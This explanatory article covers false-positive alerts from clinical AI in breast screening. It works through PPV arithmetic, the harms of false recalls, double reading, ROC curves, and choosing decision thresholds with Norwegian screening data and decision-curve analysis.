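# False-positive alerts from clinical AI: setting the decision threshold and reading flagged cases twice

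## What is a false-positive alert, and whom does it harm?

Hospitals and screening programmes use clinical artificial intelligence (AI) to check medical images and the measurements in patients' records for signs of disease. These systems look for cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), bleeding on emergency brain scans, and the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A false positive is an alert about a person who does not have the disease. In most settings, false positives outnumber correct alerts, often by a wide margin. Most of the evidence on their consequences comes from breast screening, because screening programmes have examined millions of healthy women and recorded what happened to them afterwards.

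### From a score to an alert

This kind of software is a classifier. Its developers train it on past examinations whose outcomes they know, and it then scores each new examination. A higher score means that the image more closely resembles those of people who turned out to have the disease. Someone, usually the manufacturer or the hospital, sets a threshold, and the system raises an alert for every examination that scores above it. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80, a mammogram that scores 81 becomes an AI-flagged case and one that scores 79 does not, although the difference between them may mean very little.

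Each examination then ends in one of four ways. A person with the disease either gets an alert (a true positive) or does not (a false negative, or missed case). A person without the disease either gets an alert (a false positive) or does not (a true negative). The usual measures are proportions of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test leaves unflagged.
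- Prevalence is the share of all the people tested who have the disease.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

Each threshold gives the system one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called its operating point. All of these measures require knowing who really had the disease, which in screening is determined by follow-up. For instance, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, counted a result as false-positive if no breast cancer diagnosis followed within a year and before the next screen.

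Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 0.6% of them have breast cancer, and the AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 54 of the 60 women with cancer. It also flags 10% of the 9,940 women without cancer, which makes 994 false alerts.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| No alert | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

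The PPV of an alert is 54 divided by 1,048, or about 5%. Nineteen alerts in twenty are false, from a test that is right nine times out of ten in both groups. The cause is the size of the groups: for every woman with cancer there are about 166 without, so a small error rate among the healthy swamps a high success rate among the ill. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

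In this example, changing the prevalence or specificity affects the PPV much more than changing the sensitivity. If 10% of the women had cancer, the same system would raise 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, for a PPV of 50%. At the original 0.6%, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only to 5.7%, while raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts to about 99 and lift the PPV to 35%.

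Human readers also produce many false positives. In the American figures that Ho and colleagues cite, radiologists recall 12% of women for further tests after a digital screening mammogram. Of those recalls, 4.4% lead to a cancer diagnosis, which is 0.53% of all the mammograms.

### A flag, a recall and a biopsy

Discussions of "false positives" in screening often group together events that differ greatly in the harm they do. Even specialists mix up the denominators. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, write that about 0.5% of recalled American women have cancer, but that figure is the share of screened women who have it.

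A false AI flag does the least harm when a radiologist looks at the marked spot, recognises something harmless and moves on, perhaps within seconds. The woman never hears of it, and the burden falls only on the reader and the reader's employer. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, cite a reader study in which radiologists spent 146 seconds on an examination without AI and 149 seconds with it. This suggests that false flags add little time to a read that would have happened anyway, though radiologists could have read flagged images more slowly and the rest more quickly. If a programme orders a separate full read of every flagged case, the 994 false flags in the example would add about 41 hours, at two and a half minutes each. Frequent false alarms can also blunt staff's response to true ones, especially at the bedside.

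In a false-positive recall, a woman returns for further tests and they find no cancer. In England, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false-positive screening test results*, the breast screening programme recalls about 4% of the women it screens. About 77% of those recalled, some 65,000 women a year, do not have cancer. The tests may include a clinical examination, more mammography, ultrasound and a needle biopsy. The woman worries and loses time, and in the United States she often pays part of the bill. The clinic uses appointments it could have offered to patients with symptoms. After some American recalls, the radiologist recommends short-interval follow-up, which means that the finding is probably benign and the woman is asked to return for another diagnostic mammogram in six months.

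A false positive can also cause physical harm if it leads to a biopsy, in which a doctor removes breast tissue and a pathologist finds no cancer in it. Wang and colleagues describe needle biopsies as generally safe, but for open surgical biopsies they report infection rates of 4–6% and haematoma (a collection of blood under the skin) rates of 2–10%. *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990), an early Norwegian interview study, included 30 women who had undergone a biopsy. Eight reported pain in the breast and ten reported reduced sexual sensitivity. The group is small and the surgery is dated, so these proportions are a poor guide to current practice.

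The more serious of these events are rarer. Ho and colleagues analysed 2.5 million digital mammograms, excluding each woman's first. Of these, 9.0% led to a false-positive recall, 2.1% to a false-positive recommendation of short-interval follow-up and 1.2% to a false-positive recommendation of biopsy. The risk to each woman grows with repeated screening. The researchers estimated that over ten years of annual digital mammography, 56% of women would have at least one false-positive recall and 12% at least one false-positive biopsy recommendation. Screening every two years would lower those figures to 38% and 7%. Norway recalls far fewer women. *Quality-adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* puts the Norwegian total at about 15 false-positive results per 100 women between the ages of 50 and 69.

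### What happens to women after a false-positive recall

Researchers agree that a recall causes worry but disagree about how long it lasts. The main evidence for lasting harm is a Danish study, *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013). It included 454 women with abnormal mammograms and, for each, two women with normal results from the same clinic on the same day. Over three years, the women completed a questionnaire designed for breast screening five times. Six months after the all-clear, women with false positives reported changes in their existential values as great as those reported by women with cancer. At three years, they still scored worse than women with normal results on all 12 outcomes, with P below 0.01 for four of them.

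Other work suggests that the psychological harm is limited. *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, a systematic review covering several cancers, found that anxiety and distress rose for about two weeks to a month after the test, but detected no long-term effect of a false positive. *The half-painted picture*, a review of screening and mental health, cites a meta-analysis in which women with false-positive mammograms were no more likely than others to have depressive symptoms.

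The studies may conflict partly because they used different questionnaires. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* notes that the European studies that found lasting effects used a questionnaire specific to breast screening, whereas an American study that found only transient anxiety used six questions about anxiety in general. A general scale would probably miss the dread that a woman who is not usually anxious can feel about her next mammogram. A specific scale may also register differences too small to affect daily life. The interviews by Gram and colleagues fit both findings. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the women with false positives were anxious about breast cancer, against 13% of women with negative results, yet the two groups reported the same quality of life, and 98% of those with false positives said they would attend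 again.

Attendance records are firmer evidence than stated intentions, and they show that the effect of a false positive depends on the follow-up it leads to. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) covers 3.5 million mammograms from just over a million American women between 2005 and 2017. After a true-negative result, 76.9% returned for screening within 30 months. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and other differences, the return rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after a false-positive recall that ended with extra imaging, 10.0 points lower after a recommendation of biopsy, and 15.9 points lower after a recommendation of short-interval follow-up. It is unclear why short-interval follow-up, which means a six-month wait, would deter more women than a biopsy; perhaps it is because a biopsy settles whether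 they have cancer. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024), a summary for the research consortium behind the study, adds that only 56% returned after two consecutive recommendations of short-interval follow-up.

The study was observational, and women who continued screening at a clinic outside the consortium would have appeared to have stopped. I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024) summarises an accompanying editorial, which also noted that the researchers had no data on income, insurance or language barriers.

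Women in Norway were also less likely to return after a false positive, but the difference was smaller. Larsen, Moshina and colleagues (2025), in *Re-attendance to mammographic screening after a false positive screening result*, analysed almost four million screening examinations and found that 88.3% of women attended the next round after a false positive, compared with 90.8% after a negative result. The adjusted odds of returning were 7% lower after a false positive without a biopsy and 15% lower after one with a biopsy.

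Even a small drop in attendance matters, because these women have more reason than most to keep attending. Mao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, found that Swedish women had a higher incidence of breast cancer for up to 20 years after a false positive. NEJM Journal Watch gives the 20-year incidence as 11.3%, compared with 7.3% in matched controls.

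Health systems and insurers pay as well. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that false-positive mammograms cost $2.8 billion a year in the United States.

### One reader or two

European breast screening programmes had a way to limit false-positive recalls long before AI. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is double reading, in which two readers each judge the same mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. In the United States, a single reader normally decides. Disagreements are settled by arbitration or at a consensus conference, where several readers discuss the case together. Some programmes send every proposed recall to this step, even when both readers agree. European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration but, as *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and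 discordant interpretations* notes, do not specify whether the second reader should know the first reader's opinion. Readers who do not know it recall more women and find more cancers.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, report recall decisions for 401,682 women screened at 22 English centres between 2012 and 2014. At first screens, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women, and the programme recalled 7.52% after the second reading and arbitration. At later screens, where readers can compare new images with old ones, the corresponding figures were 3.90% and 3.01%. The PPV of recall, calculated from the study's counts, was 11% at first screens and 30% at later ones.

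The same counts show that the saving came from women the readers disagreed about, 5,542 at first screens and 8,720 at later ones. If every woman both readers picked was recalled, arbitration sent fewer than a quarter of the disputed women for tests. Only 2.4% of the disputed women at first screens and 6.3% at later ones had cancer, even counting cancers that doctors diagnosed after the screen, up to and including the next screening round. Among women both readers wanted to recall, 13% at first screens and 34% at later ones had cancer.

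Arbitration also dismisses some women who do have cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* cites two studies in which interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen but before the next is due, were more common among women dismissed by a consensus meeting than among women passed by both readers. Arbitration does not remove most false recalls either. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 815 disputed cases over two years in one Northern Irish unit. The meeting recalled 312 of the women, 40 of whom had cancer.

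Adding a second reader can raise the recall rate. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single readers referred only 1.24% of women, and double reading with consensus would have raised referrals to 1.36% and sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. When readers refer so few women, arbitration has few referrals to remove, and the second reader mainly adds cancers that the first one missed. Single reading cannot fully explain the higher American recall rate, because American women often start screening at 40, when false positives are more common.

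An AI system adds its own flags to the existing arrangement. If too many of them are false, a hospital or screening programme commonly moves the decision threshold or has clinicians read the flagged cases again before anyone recalls the patient.

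## What happens to missed disease and false alarms when the threshold moves?

A hospital can move the threshold by changing one software setting, without extra staff. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more disease, and lowering it does the opposite. The number of extra cases missed for each false alarm avoided varies greatly along the scale, and the summary figures researchers usually quote do not show this variation.

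### The ROC curve

Researchers draw the trade-off between missed disease and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), the share of people without the disease whom the test flags. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

The tutorial *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* uses hypothetical blood glucose readings from ten healthy people and ten people with a disease that raises glucose. A threshold of 15 flags five of the ill people and none of the healthy ones, giving a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 9 flags four more ill people and one healthy person, which raises sensitivity to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%. A threshold of 7 flags the last ill person and two more healthy people, raising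 the rates to 100% and 30%. A threshold below every reading flags everyone. Plotted against the false-positive rate, sensitivity rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the first reductions in the threshold add mostly ill people and the later ones add mostly healthy people.

Setting the threshold only selects a point on the curve. It doesn't change the curve or the twenty readings behind it. To catch nine of the ten ill people with no false alarms, the hospital would need a test that separates the two groups better. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) explains that a more accurate test has a curve closer to the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false positives. A test that carries no information gives a straight diagonal line.

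A mammography model might work better if it could recognise harmless calcium deposits (calcifications). Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI models had both scored in the top 5%, although the women had no cancer diagnosis in the next six years. The models had marked only calcifications in about 70% of these, compared with 25% of 120 flagged mammograms that did show cancer. The most common sign in the cancer group was a spiculated mass, a lump with spiky edges, which appeared in none of the false alarms. A model that gave harmless calcifications lower scores would raise fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, whereas raising the threshold of the existing models would also discard some calcifications that are cancer. The distinction is probably harder to make than this sample suggests,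 because it included only false alarms that two radiologists had already passed as normal.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

The usual summary of a ROC curve is the area under it (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks people.

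Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC is 0.91, and doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide who needs more extensive surgery. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But no probability could then exceed 1%, so the model would never flag anyone at the 10% threshold.

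The number of alerts depends on the threshold and on how common the disease is, but the AUROC reflects neither. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two invented scores for detecting hospital patients who are about to deteriorate, which happens to about two in every 100 patients a day. The first score has an AUROC of 0.93. At a threshold that gives 85% sensitivity, it raises 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, and 11% of them are true. The second has an AUROC of only 0.88, but at 70% sensitivity it raises six alerts a day, and 30% of them are true. The second score raises fewer alerts partly because its sensitivity is set lower. However, at most about 11% of the first score's alerts are true at any threshold, so even at 70% sensitivity it would raise about 13 a day.

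A score with a larger area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can do worse at the threshold in use, because ROC curves can cross. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, describe two measures for reading heart traces that both have an AUROC of 0.74. One performs better where false positives are rare and the other where they are common. Screening programmes have to work at the far left of the plot, where false-positive rates are low, but the AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally.

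Romero-Brufau and colleagues call the AUROC misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because it measures ranking correctly however rare the disease is, and they recommend reporting it. The practical difference is small, since Van Calster's group also holds that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful. A ROC curve with its thresholds marked would help readers more than the AUROC alone, but such curves are uncommon. Whiting and colleagues found ROC curves in 15 diagnostic studies from 2004, and only two of those studies marked any thresholds on the curve.

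### A million Norwegian mammograms at four thresholds

The largest set of counts comes from Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran a commercial system called Vara on examinations from 2004 to 2021 that pairs of radiologists had originally read without AI. The radiologists had detected 5,977 cancers at screening, and there were another 1,812 interval cancers.

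The researchers defined each threshold by the share of examinations it would flag. The table shows how many cancers they found among the flagged examinations. The number of flags, the PPV and the last column are calculated from their counts. The PPV includes both kinds of cancer.

| Highest scores flagged | Flags | Screen-detected cancers flagged (of 5,977) | Interval cancers flagged (of 1,812) | PPV of a flag | Extra flags per extra cancer, from the row above |
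|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,172 | 3,795 (63.5%) | 147 (8.1%) | 38.8% | – |
| Top 2% | 20,344 | 4,548 (76.1%) | 265 (14.6%) | 23.7% | 12 |
| Top 3% | 30,516 | 4,871 (81.5%) | 344 (19.0%) | 17.1% | 25 |
| Top 10% | 101,721 | 5,546 (92.8%) | 692 (38.2%) | 6.1% | 70 |

The two columns of cancers have different denominators, so their percentages cannot be added together. Flagging the top 10% instead of the top 1% raises sensitivity from 50.6% to 80.1%, catching 6,238 of all 7,789 cancers. It also lowers specificity from 99.4% to 90.5%, which means about 89,000 more false flags. The system's AUROC for both kinds of cancer is 0.92 whether it raises 10,000 flags or 100,000.

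Suppose a programme that flags the top 3% of examinations is considering the top 10%. It would flag about 71,200 more examinations, of which 1,023 involve cancer (675 screen-detected and 348 interval). That is 1.4%, or roughly one cancer for every 70 extra flags. The rate among all examinations is 0.8%, so a flag in this range less than doubles the probability of cancer. The yield is probably lower still among the lowest-scoring examinations in the range. The PPV in the last row is higher, at 6.1% or one cancer for every 16 flags, because it includes flags the programme would get at either threshold, such as those in the top 1%, where nearly four in ten are correct. Those flags don't affect the choice between the two thresholds.

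The number of extra flags for each extra cancer also depends on what the programme uses the flags for. The radiologists found all the screen-detected cancers without AI. If two radiologists continue to read every mammogram, flagging those cancers again adds little, and only the interval cancers offer a possible gain. Moving from the top 3% to the top 10% then adds about 205 flags for each extra interval cancer. If the software replaces a reader, catching the screen-detected cancers matters too. Whether one extra cancer justifies 70 flags, or 205, depends on what each flag leads to and how much harm a missed cancer does.

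Other Norwegian data are similar. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, 10.5% of 99,489 examinations received the highest score on a ten-point scale. These included 89.7% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.6% of the interval cancers, and 6.8% of the flagged examinations involved one or the other. Martiniussen and colleagues put the share of false flags at slightly under 90% when the threshold is the top 5%, which fits between the third and fourth rows of the table. The true PPVs may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because a flag counts as false if doctors found the flagged cancer only at the next screening round.

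### Treating the lowest scores as normal

A programme can also set a low threshold and accept every examination that scores below it as normal, without a human reading. Hovda and colleagues tested this with a second score that the manufacturer designed to rule out cancer, so the results are not the exact reverse of those in the table.

If the programme had treated the lowest-scoring 50% of examinations as normal, it would have missed 21 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers, or 0.4%. At 70% it would have missed 107 (1.8%), and at 90%, 423 (7.1%). Here too, each further rise in the threshold misses more cancers for the same saving in work. Going from 50% to 70% spares the radiologists about 203,000 examinations and misses one more cancer for every 2,400 spared. Going from 70% to 90% spares the same number but misses one more cancer for every 640.

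The low-scoring groups also contained 18.9% of the interval cancers at the 50% level, 34.5% at 70% and 61.6% at 90%. The radiologists had also missed these cancers at screening, so leaving the mammograms unread would not have added to the misses. With interval cancers counted as misses, double reading had a sensitivity of 76.7%, and leaving 70% of the examinations unread would have lowered it by about 1.4 percentage points.

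Some of the cancers missed at the 70% level were hard to see. In 40 of the 107, one radiologist had scored the mammogram as normal and the other as probably benign. But in 12, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion, and the researchers concluded that the system should most likely have scored these higher.

### The same exchange in lung scans

Lung CT shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) describes software that marks possible nodules, or small growths, on chest scans. It is meant to save time for people who label scans for research, not to diagnose patients. One stage scores each candidate nodule for malignancy and passes on those above a threshold.

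The developers tried a series of thresholds on about 1,560 candidates, including 417 cancers. At 0.02, the software missed no cancers but forwarded 98% of the candidates, so it saved almost no work. At 0.08, it missed 10 cancers and forwarded 82%. At 0.10, the setting the developers chose, it missed 20 and forwarded 72%. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.08 removed 251 false candidates, but raising it from 0.08 to 0.10 removed only 141 more, with 10 additional cancers missed each time. These rates are not comparable with the Norwegian ones, because an earlier stage had already selected the candidates and more than a quarter of them were cancers.

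An average can hide the effect of a threshold. In a separate test, Tushar and Lo raised the threshold for detecting nodules of any kind from 0.05 to 0.50. Candidates fell from 6,249 to 3,356, and missed nodules rose from 46 to 84. Their summary measure, the average sensitivity at seven fixed false-positive rates, barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. Like the AUROC, it mainly reflects how well the software ranks candidates. The test counted nodules, some of them in simulated scans, so the results don't show how many patients would have been diagnosed late.

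### Flagged cancers that a reader might still have passed

In a retrospective study, the software scores an old image and nobody acts on the result. This matters most for interval cancers, since some were not visible at screening, so a high score may have been a coincidence.

Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examined 120 interval cancers whose earlier mammograms had received the highest score from another system, Transpara. Its mark matched the cancer's location in 93 of them (78%). Four radiologists reviewed the images and judged 37 of these 93 earlier mammograms to be truly negative. In another 31, they saw only vague signs that would probably not have led to a recall. The remaining 25, or 21% of the 120, were 13 obvious misses and 12 subtle findings that a reader would not necessarily have recalled. The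 count of 25 may be too high, because the reviewers knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes faint signs easier to recognise.

Hovda and colleagues did not check whether Vara's flags marked the right place. If the proportion in the Transpara review applied to their data, only about 144 of the 692 interval cancers in the top 10% would have been both correctly marked and visible enough to give a reader a reasonable chance of acting. Human readers had already noticed some of the flagged cases. For 51 of the 147 interval cancers in the top 1%, at least one radiologist had sent the case to the consensus meeting at the time, and 21 of those women were then recalled but no cancer was found.

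## Where should the threshold be set?

Which Norwegian threshold is best depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good a true alarm does. Decision theory converts a judgement about those two quantities into a threshold.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed case

Let B be the benefit of raising an alert about someone who has the disease, and C the cost of raising one about someone who does not. If a person's probability of disease is p, an alert has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

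p > C ÷ (C + B)

The right-hand side is called the threshold probability. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so they don't need to be valued separately. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so the doctor considers finding one cancer worth nine unnecessary biopsies, and the threshold probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A more effective treatment raises B and lowers the threshold.

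This rule needs a probability, and many AI scores are not probabilities. A score of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer. A hospital can instead look for the best point on the ROC curve. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the condition as a slope:

slope = [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × (C ÷ B)

The slope is the sensitivity gained for each unit of false-positive rate added. Prevalence matters because the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. The Norwegian data contain about 130 examinations without cancer for each one with it, so a percentage point of false-positive rate covers about 130 times as many examinations as a percentage point of sensitivity. If finding one cancer justifies 50 false flags, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra point of false-positive rate adds at least 2.6 points of sensitivity.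 If cancer were present in 10% of examinations, 0.18 points would be enough, and the best threshold would be much lower.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the same reasoning into a measure for comparing tests. For n people and a threshold probability p, with TP true positives and FP false positives:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

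The factor p ÷ (1 − p) equals C ÷ B. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate, since it converts false positives into the same units as true positives so that they can be subtracted. A net benefit of 0.004 is equivalent to finding four cancers per 1,000 women with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots a test's net benefit against the threshold probability, with two reference lines, one for acting on everybody and one for acting on nobody. The test is worth using only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. People disagree about how many false positives they would accept for each true positive, and the curve shows whether their disagreement would change the choice.

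The table below shows net benefit per 1,000 examinations, calculated with the formula from the Norwegian counts at three exchange rates. The cancers include interval cancers.

| Examinations flagged | One cancer worth 20 false flags | Worth 50 | Worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 3.57 | 3.75 | 3.81 |
| Top 2% | 3.97 | 4.43 | 4.58 |
| Top 3% | 3.88 | 4.63 | 4.88 |
| Top 10% | 1.44 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
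| All | −42.0 | −12.2 | −2.3 |

The best policy is to flag the top 2% at the first exchange rate, the top 3% at the second and the top 10% at the third. Flagging 10% beats flagging 3% only if one detected cancer is worth more than about 69 false flags. Leaving out the interval cancers, many of which a reader might have passed as normal anyway, raises that figure to about 104.

To judge whether finding one cancer is worth 69 false flags, a programme can look to common medical practice, as *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests. The Norwegian radiologists recalled 32,840 women and found 5,977 cancers, or about 4.5 false-positive recalls for each cancer. The American recall figures in Ho and colleagues' study give about 22. These are averages, and a programme must accept more false positives per cancer among the women whose mammograms look least suspicious.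 Even so, most programmes would probably consider 69 false-positive recalls for one cancer too many, though they might accept 69 brief looks at a mammogram.

### Rules that developers use instead

Developers often choose a threshold by a rule that mentions neither C nor B. Each rule still implies a ratio between them.

The best-known rule is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes the index as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but the equal weight applies to their rates, not to the number of people affected. Maximising the index sets the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which is right only if the threshold probability equals the prevalence. In the Norwegian data, that would mean finding one cancer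 is worth about 130 false flags, and the index favours flagging the top 10%. In a clinic where 10% of patients had cancer, it would mean finding one is worth nine false flags. Smits (2010) objects in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this implied ratio changes with prevalence, although the harm of missing a cancer does not.

Rousson and Zumbrunn modelled deaths from coronary heart disease over 30 years in 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. They used Youden's index to set the cut-off at a risk of 0.306. Using that cut-off was worse than treating everybody for a doctor willing to treat at a much lower risk, and worse than treating nobody for a doctor who would treat only at a much higher one.

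Another rule fixes the sensitivity in advance. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a threshold set at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer in the test data. If radiologists had not read the examinations below it, they would have avoided 43.8% of the reading and 31.7% of the unnecessary recalls without missing a cancer. Requiring 100% sensitivity implies that any number of false alarms is acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. The threshold also depends on a single woman's score, and a larger sample would probably include a cancer that scored lower. In the much larger Norwegian sample, treating the lowest-scoring 50% as normal missed 21 cancers. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) calculated its threshold on separate validation data, which is safer.

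Developers can also set the threshold so that the software flags as many examinations as a typical radiologist would. This adopts the radiologists' own trade-off between false positives and missed cancers without examining it, and radiologists differ. Across the ten Norwegian centres that Hovda and colleagues studied, 4.6% to 12.7% of examinations were sent to a consensus meeting, and 1.9% to 4.2% of women were recalled. Software matched to the centre with the lowest consensus rate would flag little more than a third as many examinations as software matched to the centre with the highest.

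Finally, a hospital can set the threshold so that it flags only as many cases as its staff can handle. This makes most sense when the follow-up is scarce or expensive. *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026* (Strand, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of extra MRI scans for women whose mammograms readers had passed as normal. The trial invited only those with AI scores in the top 6.9%. If capacity is fixed, following up the highest scores first is the best use of it. But staffing then determines how many false flags the programme accepts to find one cancer. A programme that can follow up only the top 3% is acting as if finding a cancer were worth fewer than 69 false flags. If its doctors think it is worth more, the programme needs more staff.

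*From blue November to broader diagnosis* calls the choice between more false alarms and more missed cases a clinical decision, not a statistical one. In ordinary care, a doctor can make that choice with each patient. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, which applies decision curves to an AI system for eye disease, notes that some doctors would act at a 10% risk of blinding disease and others only at 20%. The first group would accept up to nine false alarms to find one true case, and the second up to four.

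A screening programme normally has to use one threshold for everyone, and the vendor has often narrowed the options. Vara, the system in the Norwegian study, lets the customer choose what share of examinations to label negative or positive. Other products offer a few presets, or a score from 1 to 10. If a buyer can get the counts of true and false flags at each preset for patients like its own, it can calculate the net benefit without access to the software. Without those counts, the buyer is accepting the vendor's judgement about how much a missed cancer matters.

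### What a flag leads to

C, the cost of a false flag, depends on what follows the flag, so the threshold and the use of a second reader should be decided together. If a flag leads straight to a recall, C is the full cost of a false-positive recall. If a radiologist reads the flagged case again first, most false flags take up only reading time, which justifies a lower threshold.

Suppose the radiologist recalls a share s of the flagged women who have cancer and a share f of those who do not, and that each reading costs R. With C now standing for a false-positive recall, a flag is worthwhile when:

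p > (R + f × C) ÷ (s × B + f × C)

In an invented example, finding one cancer is worth 30 false-positive recalls, a reading is a twentieth as burdensome as a recall, and the radiologist recalls 60% of the flagged women with cancer and 5% of those without. Recalling every flagged woman would be justified above a 3.2% probability of cancer, and a second look would be justified above 0.55%. In the Norwegian data, 1.4% of the examinations between the top 3% and the top 10% involved cancer, which would justify a second look but not a recall on these values.

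The result is sensitive to the price of a reading. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, cite a Canadian analysis in which each recall led to about 86 Canadian dollars in diagnostic costs, and an Ontario fee of about 31 dollars for reading a mammogram. In money alone, a reading costs over a third as much as a recall. Using that ratio in the formula raises the threshold for a second look to about 2.3%, which the extra Norwegian flags would not meet. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on counting a woman's worry and lost time as a large part of the harm of recalling her.

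Whether a second look is worthwhile also depends on which cancers remain to be found. After double reading, only interval cancers remain, and they account for about 0.5% of the extra flags. That is just below the 0.55% needed to justify a second look, even if the radiologist would recognise 60% of them. If the radiologist would recognise only 21%, as Koch and colleagues' review suggests, the threshold would be 1.6%.

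Reading time is a fairly small obstacle. Reading the 71,200 extra flags once more, at two and a half minutes each, would take about 3,000 hours per million examinations, adding 3.5% to the time double reading already takes. According to Hovda and colleagues, sending the top 1% straight to a consensus meeting would raise the share of examinations discussed there only from 8.8% to 9.2%, because radiologists had already sent many of them. A programme short of radiologists would still have to take the extra hours from other patients.

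The effect of a lower threshold on readers' attention is harder to plan for. Radiologists change how readily they recall women as the proportion with cancer changes, and lowering the threshold from the top 3% to the top 10% cuts the PPV of a flag from 17% to 6%. Suppose the reader acts on 60% of the cancers among the top 3%. If seeing more false flags reduced that to 50% among the top 10%, the programme would act on about 3,120 cancers instead of 3,130, and the extra 71,200 readings would have gained nothing. A lower threshold can therefore do harm by making readers less likely to act on cancers that were already being flagged. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats s as fixed.

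### Dismiss, read or escalate

A programme can set two thresholds and apply the decision rule at each. It leaves cases below the lower threshold unread, or has fewer people read them, and sends cases above the upper threshold to a consensus meeting. Radiologists read the rest as usual.

With Vara set to label the lowest-scoring 70% of the Norwegian examinations negative and the highest-scoring 3% positive, cancer was present in about one in 970 of the negative group, one in 150 of the middle group and one in six of the positive group. The middle group had almost the same cancer rate as the whole population, so radiologists learned almost nothing from a score in that range.

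At the lower threshold, a false alarm mainly means that radiologists read a normal mammogram. Raising the share of mammograms the AI dismisses from 50% to 70% saves nearly 200 hours of double reading for each extra screen-detected cancer missed. Raising it from 70% to 90% saves only about 54 hours for each. A programme willing to spend up to 100 hours of radiologists' time to avoid missing one cancer would raise the share to 70% but not to 90%.

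Norway is testing a more cautious arrangement in a randomised trial. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, the trial began in November 2024 and is due to include 150,000 women. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 7, and two read those that score 8 to 10. Examinations that score above 9.8 go to the consensus meeting whatever the readers decide. Because at least one radiologist reads every examination, the lower threshold is less risky, though it also saves less work.

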